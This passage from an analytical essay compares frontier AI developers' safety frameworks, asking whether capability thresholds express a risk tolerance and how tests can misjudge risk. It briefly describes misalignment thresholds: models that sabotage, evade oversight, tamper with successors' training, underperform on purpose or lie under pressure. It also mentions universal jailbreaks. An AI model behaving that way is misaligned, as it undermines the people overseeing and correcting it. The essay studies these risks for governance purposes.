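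| **Automated R&D in key domains.** The model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical AI development, assess alignment, strengthen red-teaming and publish externally reviewed risk reports. | A strong argument that users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. |

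The middle column lists what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do. The right column lists more demanding recommendations, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It makes some narrower promises that depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else in building a model past the R&D threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

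These thresholds concern very large harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for risks such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and for novel weapons it means events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It gives no likelihood for any of them. The recommendations depend on whether a harm becomes "significantly" more likely and whether the argument that it won't is "strong".

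Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example of such an argument. Its case about misaligned AI consists of eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and others concern the company's chances of catching the problem in time. Only the first of these is about capability. The case could still hold as a model gained abilities, as long as the other claims provided more of the support.

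Anthropic heads its first column "capability or usage threshold". Whether a system meets the misalignment threshold, for example, depends partly on its usage, including how much people rely on it and what it can access. The same model might meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not as a travel agency's chatbot.

The R&D threshold is even further from measuring one model's ability. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In that case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

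"Doubling" the speed of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computation and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the speed of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve this, because twice the input does not always give twice the progress.

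Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The July revision clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only restore progress to its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

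Because expectations count, the company can meet this threshold before any particular model does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

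### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, comes closest to defining the harm in figures. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people and cost $20 billion would fall below both figures, though it would be a disaster by any ordinary standard. The definition supplies the first of the five elements of a tolerance statement, the harm and its severity. It omits the second, because OpenAI does not state what likelihood of severe harm it would accept.

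OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them by asking whether the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either too fast or too lasting to remedy afterwards. Measurability is an odd criterion if the aim is to cover the worst risks, because a risk can be severe even when nobody can test for it. OpenAI puts some less developed cases, such as models that underperform on purpose, in a separate group for further research.

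Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human intervention.

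In cybersecurity, a High rating means that a model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to be rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this rating by saying that the model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

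For self-improvement, OpenAI sets its High threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. One way to reach Critical, its top threshold, is a sustained speed-up in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic sets its top threshold much lower, at a doubling, so the two companies could agree on how fast AI research was moving but disagree about whether it had reached their top threshold. A threefold acceleration, for example, could meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's in this way.

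The levels also require safeguards at different times. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, because a model that can break into well-defended systems or improve itself could do damage before it is deployed.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

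### Google DeepMind's other levels

Google DeepMind has four critical levels besides the one for CBRN weapons, and two of them cover misuse. A model reaches the cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The harmful manipulation level, which the company calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, resulting in severe harm. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers manipulating the public.

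The remaining two levels concern AI research. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. Like Anthropic's doubling, this level describes a change that has happened in the field or the company, but it has no numerical cutoff. "ML R&D automation level 1" instead describes a model's ability to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

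The company recommends RAND's security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with 2+ for all the misuse levels. It bases these recommendations partly on how burdensome the security would be. For cyber, it reasons that automated defences and society's adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model, so stricter security is probably not worth the extra burden on innovation. For full automation, it thinks exceptional security is worth the burden, because a thief with enough computing power could soon have models far more capable than the stolen one. These choices reflect a view about acceptable risk, but a reader has to infer it from the security levels.

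A separate tracked level covers misalignment. A model reaches it when it can find out enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This sets a low bar for taking precautions. A 1% chance would presumably be enough, since few people would say they had ruled out a risk of that size.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still gave version 3.1 as the newest in late July 2026.

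### Meta, xAI and Cohere

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then described threat scenarios that could produce them. It rated a model High if the model gave significant uplift towards carrying out a scenario but did not fully enable it, and Critical if the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would not release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a Critical one.

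This builds safeguards and context into the threshold itself, so it is closer to a limit on residual risk than Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds. But if two companies have models that enable the same attack, neither model "uniquely" enables it, and each company could conclude that its own model is not Critical. Meta also didn't specify how likely a scenario must be. Its ratings depend on how much a model contributes to a scenario, but a model could make a scenario possible that almost nobody would attempt.

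xAI went for numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control it used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure, and set the limit at a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. Anyone with the same test set could check whether a model met these limits, which is more than one can say for "significant uplift".

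But these are limits on behaviour. The first measures how well a model's refusals and filters work, and a model with no knowledge of biology could fail it by giving useless answers instead of refusing. The 1 in 20 figure is also not a likelihood of harm. A model that received 100,000 restricted queries in a year and answered just under 5% of them would give almost 5,000 answers. Those answers might lead to no attacks or several, depending on who asked and how good the answers were.

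Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, chose not to base its 2025 framework on capability thresholds. It argued that research on how likely dangerous capabilities were to arise and cause real harm was still immature, and it preferred to assess risks in the settings where its customers use its models. This approach fits NIST's view that risk depends on context, and it is reasonable for risks such as a model leaking personnel files. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because a developer learns little about what someone could do with stolen weights by studying how customers use the model.

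### The thresholds side by side

The table leaves the likelihood blank wherever a developer states no probability of harm. This includes xAI, whose figure is a rate of answered queries.

| Framework | Threshold | Harm behind it | Stated likelihood of harm | Action triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known types of weapon | Catastrophic damage | | ASL-3 protections or better |
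| Anthropic | Replaces rare weapons specialists | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse | | Equally strong protections over more uses, advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Could commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting | Irreversibly higher odds of a global catastrophe | | Public reporting on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Threats to international security, disruption of the balance of power | | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, external review |
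| OpenAI | High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical | The same, by an unprecedented route | | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber and manipulation critical levels | "Severe" harm, without a figure | | Security level 2+, safety case and review before external release |
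| Google DeepMind | AI research critical levels | Society less able to manage AI risks | | Security level 3 or 4, safety case and review before external or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked levels | Significant CBRN harm, or loss of human control | | Residual risk assessment and proportionate safeguards |
| Meta (2025) | High: significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Catastrophic outcome | | No release until the risk is moderate |
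| Meta (2025) | Critical: uniquely enables a threat scenario | Catastrophic outcome | | Stop development |
| xAI (2025) | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted weapons queries | Biological or chemical attack | | No deployment until the rate falls |

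## The argument that a capability threshold expresses a risk tolerance

None of these developers states how likely a severe harm may become before the company would refuse to release a model. A defender of capability thresholds can reply that their policies imply a likelihood. The weight limit on a bridge mentions no probability of collapse, yet the engineer who set it had some idea of how small that probability should be. On this view, a company that decides which abilities call for which safeguards has also decided how much risk to accept. The argument runs as follows:

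1. A severe harm of a given kind requires a given capability.
2. Below that capability, the model's contribution to the risk is acceptable.
3. Above it, the required safeguards bring the risk back to an acceptable level.
4. Tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on.

Therefore the threshold and its safeguards together state a risk tolerance.

This argument is a reconstruction, but Koessler and colleagues come close to it when they classify capability thresholds as "risk acceptance criteria", conditions under which an organization finds a risk acceptable. A company may go ahead if its model is below the threshold, or above it with adequate safety measures in place. Such criteria don't have to contain a number. For example, nuclear operators must make risk as low as reasonably practicable.

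### What the premises rest on

The idea that a severe harm requires a particular capability comes from breaking an attack into steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has three stages with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, which multiply to about 0.008. A model that makes the first two stages certain raises the total only to 0.01, while one that raises the last stage to 0.1 raises the total to about 0.08. So a developer has good reason to focus more on the ability that would help with the hardest stage than on the others.

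This reasoning assumes that attackers cannot avoid the hardest stage. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can choose between several routes for acquiring material and for delivering it. Their chance of passing such a stage is at least as high as their chance on the best single route, so an estimate that considers only one route will tend to be too low. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to erode barriers that now depend on hands-on skill, so an attack may require different abilities in three years. They therefore treat the protection from those barriers as "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

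The second premise, that a model below the threshold adds only an acceptable risk, follows partly from the first. If an attack can't succeed without a certain kind of help, a model that can't give that help adds almost no risk. But abilities usually grow gradually, and a model slightly below the threshold gives only slightly less help than one slightly above it. The premise therefore needs either a sharp step at the threshold, which would be a fact about the technology, or a judgment that the help available below it is small enough, which is a matter of risk tolerance. That judgment depends on factors that no test of the model can reveal. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skills, their willingness to use the model and how well society has prepared.

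The most useful source on the premise about safeguards is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which finds two types of threshold used in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold", or residual risk threshold, determines whether a model with that ability is safe to release or train further once the safeguards are in place. On this account, the residual risk threshold is the limit on risk, and the capability threshold determines when the developer has to apply it. The report's examples of the limit are all qualitative. Microsoft evaluates whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon evaluates whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks".

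Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a firmer version in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer converts its qualitative risk levels into numbers, sets a limit T on expected harm (annual deaths, for example) and argues that the model with its safeguards stays below T. They describe the aim as making the risk comparable to that of a less capable model without safeguards. This standard is attractive because it gives the developer a baseline for the safeguarded model. It also makes the third premise depend on the second, because if a model just below the threshold already poses too much risk, safeguards that only bring risk back down to that level are too weak. The third premise also assumes that developers apply the safeguards and keep them working.

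The premise about testing has the most practical support, since a developer can run a model through a task and see whether it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold based on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An outside tester could check this if everyone agrees on the number of trials and the amount of computation in advance. The number of trials matters because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, and the amount of computation matters because models get further when they can work for longer.

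Tests of how much a model helps people are harder to interpret. In one design, people without expertise draw up attack plans with or without the model, and experts grade the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) adopts the requirement in developers' policies that the improvement be "material", meaning both statistically significant and of meaningful size. Statistics can settle whether an improvement is significant, but how large it has to be to matter depends on how much extra risk one is willing to accept. So even these tests require some judgment about risk tolerance before anyone looks at a result.

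Tests are also subject to error, so measured capability can differ from actual risk. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold below the capability level it is worried about. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a safety margin, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often leave it out.

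### A simple model of the risk

The word "acceptable" appears in two of the premises, and neither explains it. A small calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are purely illustrative. They concern one kind of catastrophic attack, and the formula is a simplified relative of those that Clymer and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues use:

*expected extra catastrophes a year = attempts a year × share of attempts that get past safeguards × rise in the chance of success due to the model*

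Suppose ten groups a year attempt the attack, and the model's full help raises each group's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.005, an increase of 0.004. The safeguards stop nine attempts in ten from getting that help, so the share that gets it is 0.1. The model then adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.004 catastrophes a year, or one every 250 years on average.

If the safeguards fail entirely, the share becomes 1 and the model adds 0.04 expected catastrophes a year, or one every 25 years. If the safeguards work but only one group a year makes an attempt, it adds 0.0004, or one every 2,500 years. The risk varies a hundredfold across the three cases, but the model's capability is the same in each. It would therefore score the same on every test and fall on the same side of every capability threshold.

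Anterola and colleagues build the same point into their formula by multiplying expected harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that any customer can use through a public interface, below 1 if the developer vets its customers, and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights.

### Running the model backwards

A developer can also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a tolerance the capability at which it should act. Dividing the tolerance by the number of attempts and by the share that gets past safeguards gives the largest rise in the chance of success that the tolerance permits. With ten attempts and a tolerance of 0.001 catastrophes a year, the permitted rise is 0.001 if a tenth of attempts get past the safeguards and 0.0001 if all of them do.

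| Situation | Attempts a year | Share past safeguards | Extra catastrophes a year if the rise is 0.004 | Largest rise permitted by a tolerance of 0.001 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards work | 10 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Safeguards fail | 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Safeguards work, few attackers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The model with a rise of 0.004 is within the tolerance only when there are few attackers. With ten attempts a year, it would need safeguards that let through no more than one in forty.

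This calculation shows how a capability threshold could express a tolerance. A company that accepts 0.001 extra catastrophes a year and expects ten attempts can release a model without safeguards if the model raises an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.0001. Above that, it needs safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. These are enough until the rise reaches 0.001, where the company needs a second threshold with stronger safeguards. Given the assumptions about attackers, anyone could work out the tolerance from the two thresholds and their safeguards. The argument succeeds in this example because the company started from a tolerance and knew how well its safeguards worked.

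The company can easily put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose it puts its only threshold at a rise of 0.001 because that rise is tolerable with working safeguards. It would then release a model with a rise of 0.0009 without safeguards, adding 0.009 catastrophes a year, nine times the tolerance. A slightly more capable model with a rise of 0.0011 would get the safeguards and add only 0.0011, so the model just below the threshold would be about eight times as dangerous as the one just above it. To keep every release within the tolerance, the company has to put its first threshold where a model without safeguards would reach the limit.

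A developer also has to translate the permitted rise into something it can test. No trial with human participants is likely to detect a rise of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of a successful attack, so the developer has to pick a proxy task. How much risk the threshold allows in practice then depends heavily on which task it picks.

Anterola and colleagues run a calculation of this kind for cybercrime, but solve for access instead of capability. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They say that most of the inputs are their own guesses, and the estimate leaves out what defenders gain from AI. They rely only on the finding that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, which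 holds across their range of estimates for existing cybercrime.

### What the simple model assumes

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, as does Clymer and colleagues' version. This is convenient but may be badly wrong, because a model that makes an attack easier may also tempt more people to try. Suppose the model draws in ten more groups, for a total of twenty, each with an average chance of success of 0.0014 (the original 0.001 plus a tenth of 0.004). Twenty attempts give 0.028 expected catastrophes a year. Without the model, ten attempts would have given 0.010, so the model adds 0.018, more than four times the original figure. Putting twenty attempts into the formula gives only 0.008, because the formula leaves out the chance that the new groups would succeed even without the model's help. Anterola and colleagues raise the related possibility that, once AI systems can carry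 out cyberattacks on their own at machine speed, the number of attacks will depend on the systems' capabilities rather than the number of criminals.

The formula also treats safeguards as a filter that blocks either all of the model's help or none of it. Clymer and colleagues instead assume that safeguards slow attackers down. Someone who has to spend weeks looking for a way around a filter may give up, or may have less time left for the attack itself. This assumption is more realistic, but it requires estimates of how long attackers are willing to persist.

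An average share of 0.1 can include large swings from year to year. The safeguards might stop nine attempts in ten every year, or they might stop everything for nine years and nothing in the tenth. The long-run average is the same, but in the bad year the model adds risk at a rate of 0.04. Safeguards could fail this way if somebody found and shared a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a failure using example numbers. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, and they assume the developer can respond within one month, by restricting access if necessary. The developer would not have time to respond to an attack that takes days to prepare.

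Finally, the formula counts every catastrophe as equally severe and leaves out every other kind of harm. Its inputs would have to come from incident data or expert judgment, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a procedure for obtaining them. None of these simplifications supports the idea that capability alone determines the risk, and correcting most of them would add quantities that a capability test doesn't measure.

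### Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's division of labour

Koessler and colleagues' 2024 paper, written when only three developers had published capability thresholds, remains the most careful comparison of the two approaches. They place capability between training computation, which is easy to measure but a weak indicator of risk, and risk itself, which is very hard to measure. They conclude that the different thresholds "are not substitutes for each other" because each serves a different purpose.

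Their main reason for preferring risk thresholds in principle is that these refer directly to harm. A company that limits capabilities may choose a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Limiting the expected number of deaths avoids this mistake, though the company can still get the estimate wrong. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. If it instead sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately, by asking experts in each field what seems worrying, it may accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. With a common unit, it could see the difference and move its safety effort to where it would do the most good.

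A threshold also ties a risk estimate to a decision, whereas a company without one can estimate a risk and then do nothing about it. And because a limit on risk leaves the choice of safeguards open, a regulator doesn't have to require a particular filter that may be obsolete in a year. Companies would also have a reason to look for cheaper and better ways to meet the limit.

However, the risk is hard to estimate. Incident data are scarce, the worst events are rare, and nobody understands very well how AI systems work or why they fail. General-purpose models also have so many uses that someone has to decide which consequences count. To counter companies' incentive to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no one person controls the final figure. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps with devising a biological weapon, and another how much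 it helps with acquiring the materials. Capability tests have problems too, but Koessler and colleagues consider test results much less uncertain than risk estimates.

They recommend three steps. A company first defines how much risk it would accept. It then uses a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level and the safeguards that would keep it below. Finally, it relies mainly on these capability thresholds to decide whether to train or release a model. This is a more elaborate version of the backwards calculation. They cite a precedent in US nuclear regulation, where the regulator uses general safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements. Plant staff can then follow the requirements without estimating the risk of an accident each time.

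Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds "inform", but not determine, where a company sets its capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a company with poor data, but each such exception weakens the connection between the threshold and the company's risk tolerance. If the company doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold reflects the stated tolerance, the capability's benefits or doubts about the estimate.

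Capability thresholds can also be too strict. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Since attackers may lack access to a model and society may improve its defences, ignoring likelihood can produce thresholds that are lower than necessary. In the simple model, suppose a company sets its threshold at a rise of 0.0001 because it assumes ten attackers and no working safeguards. If there were one attacker and the safeguards worked, the threshold would be a hundred times too strict.

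*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds but allows a second way of setting them. A developer can start from an unacceptable risk, or start from a baseline, such as what threat actors can already do, and put the threshold just above it. The baseline method is much easier, but it only identifies models that would increase risk and doesn't establish how large an increase would be unacceptable.

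### The Frontier Model Forum's defence

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, makes a more modest case for capability thresholds. Its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them an "effective compromise" between limits on computation and limits on risk. Computation is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and developers can't yet estimate risk reliably enough to depend on risk limits. They can act on a capability threshold while their risk estimates are still poor.

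The brief also argues that thresholds are useful because companies set them in advance. Strong security and misuse filters can take a long time to build, so a developer needs to know early which capabilities will require them. Without a predefined threshold, decisions about safety measures could become ad hoc. The Forum's later technical report adds that the if-then structure helps companies avoid building safeguards too early or too late.

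The Forum concedes that capability is "an indirect proxy for risk" and that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. It sees some promise in thresholds that start from outcomes, as Meta's did, because these could link capability to risk. It also expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if risk can be estimated robustly.

This is a good defence of capability thresholds as triggers. The Forum speaks for the companies whose policies it is defending, but Koessler and colleagues, who are independent researchers, make the same main point about the difficulty of estimating risk. The defence gives much less support to the claim that a capability threshold states a tolerance. The brief describes thresholds in general as "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk", but a boundary can hardly be clear while the acceptable level is undecided.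 The technical report, published four months later, lists "What level of frontier AI risk is acceptable?" among the questions that remain open, and adds that the answer requires public debate and that developers can't settle it alone.

### Can a threshold reveal a tolerance that nobody stated?

The central objection to the argument is that we cannot infer a company's risk tolerance from a threshold that the company did not derive from a stated level of risk. In the simple model, the tolerance equals attempts × share of attempts that get past safeguards × permitted rise, and a capability threshold supplies at most the last of these. Suppose two companies both act at a rise of 0.001. One expects one attempt a year and safeguards that stop nine in ten, which implies a tolerance of 0.0001 catastrophes a year. The other expects a hundred attempts a year and safeguards that always fail, which implies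 a tolerance of 0.1. Their published thresholds could be identical even though their tolerances differ by a factor of 1,000.

The bridge has the same problem. An inspector can't tell from the sign alone whether the engineer accepted a one in a million chance of collapse or one in a thousand. The inspector could find out from the engineer's calculations. But if somebody had chosen ten tonnes without any calculations, because the next bridge along had a ten-tonne limit, nobody would have decided what chance of collapse to accept.

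Outsiders could estimate the missing quantities, the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards, and calculate how much risk the company's policy allows. This is worth doing, and the public would learn something important from it. But the result would be a risk the company is taking by someone else's estimates, knowingly or not, rather than a limit the company has set. The company may believe the risk is far lower and might change its policy if convinced otherwise.

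Another reply is that companies may have derived their thresholds from a level of risk and kept the derivation private. The thresholds would then express a tolerance only to people inside the company. This is hard to rule out, but the published policies give little sign of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI at 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It gives partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which it calls a "proto-risk tolerance", but finds that the company's capability thresholds "are not explicitly linked" to that definition. Anterola and colleagues write that companies produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

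Ziosi and colleagues write that a threshold of this kind "primarily captures the possibility of harm", and that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete scenario with some likelihood. For example, a company can't work out from the capability threshold whether its filter needs to stop 90% or 99% of attempts, whereas in the simple model it can work this out from the risk tolerance.

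One test of whether a threshold expresses a risk tolerance is whether it would move if the tolerance changed. If the company that accepts 0.001 catastrophes a year decided to accept only half as many, its first threshold would drop from a rise of 0.0001 to a rise of 0.00005. Anterola and colleagues' proposed cyber threshold would not move. They place its lowest level at the point where a model first completes the whole simulated attack, and they say this would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. This is reasonable because going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a real change that outsiders can verify. The threshold is a sound trigger for stronger safeguards, but it would be the same for a society willing to accept ten times as much risk.

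## How measured capability can differ from actual risk

A capability threshold works as a trigger only if the developer's tests show when a model has reached it. The risk the model then poses also depends on factors such as who can use it and which protections are running. So a developer can misjudge what its model can do, or judge that correctly and still misjudge the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence about these problems in 2026.

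### What a failed test leaves open

If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the tester knows that it can do so, but if it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore lists "lower bounds on capabilities" among the things that tests can establish. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

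Under-elicitation is the failure to draw out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, the tools it has and the other systems it interacts with, and that no tester can try every combination. The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one working answer.

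Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to write an attack gets the same mark as one that can't. Developers deal with this by testing versions without the usual protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. OpenAI runs a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym without the filters it applies to customers, to estimate the most a model could do. This is the right way to measure capability, but it tests the least protected version of a model.

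Tests with human participants can also understate how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a design in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. Volunteers may have only days for this, rather than the months an attacker may have. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that sustained use of a model probably raises risk more than a single conversation. If so, short trials will tend to underestimate the added risk. Mowshowitz adds that one conversation could still be enough for someone with only one obstacle left.

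Small samples make these problems worse. If a model fails ten out of ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. It would have to fail about 370 trials in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%, and even then the result would apply only to the prompts and tools tested.

### Ruling a capability out

A developer with these results can say that it has not shown the capability to be present, but it can't yet say that the capability is absent. What it does next depends on who has the burden of proof. A weak test benefits the company if safeguards are required only once someone demonstrates the dangerous capability, but puts it at a disadvantage if safeguards are required unless the company can rule that capability out.

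When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed the capability threshold. Scores on Anthropic's weapons tests had improved to the point where the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic science background make weapons.

Anthropic was still working on this basis as of the August 2026 Risk Report. In an outside review of the weapons assessment for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR (2026) notes that the company treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. In the September system card, Anthropic stated outright that Mythos 5.1 has this ability, which it labels CB-1.

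The uncertainty has since moved up to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of functionally replacing rare experts. Both findings can be true, since a model can greatly help a specialist without being able to replace one. But the difference is small, and somebody has to decide whether a set of test results shows significant help or functional replacement.

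MCNAIR encourages Anthropic to gather better evidence for that decision by developing new tests with third parties, running more studies with people and commissioning independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic had introduced on 28 May 2026, three months and several models earlier. The advice seems right because a precautionary rule makes up for weak tests only where the company applies it, and at CB-2 Anthropic relied on its best judgment instead of treating the threshold as crossed.

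### Saturated tests

A test saturates when the best models score so near the top that further improvement no longer changes the result. A high score still shows that a model has the skill in question, and saturation does little harm when the threshold is well below the test's ceiling. It matters for the next threshold up, because a model slightly above that ceiling gets the same score as one far above it.

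When Anthropic discussed the risk from automated AI research in August, it was less confident than before because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability. Its statement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, was about Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic still rated the risk as low.

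The company's other evidence was mixed. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff at 85%. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with roughly a month of progress, but its lead of 12.5 percentage points on CoBench looks like more than that. Mowshowitz guesses that the index score is too low because Anthropic did not build Model 2 for general use. That may be so, but the estimated size of the improvement still depends on which measure one trusts.

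METR, an outside reviewer, had already questioned how well test results supported Anthropic's conclusions on this subject. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR had access to some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

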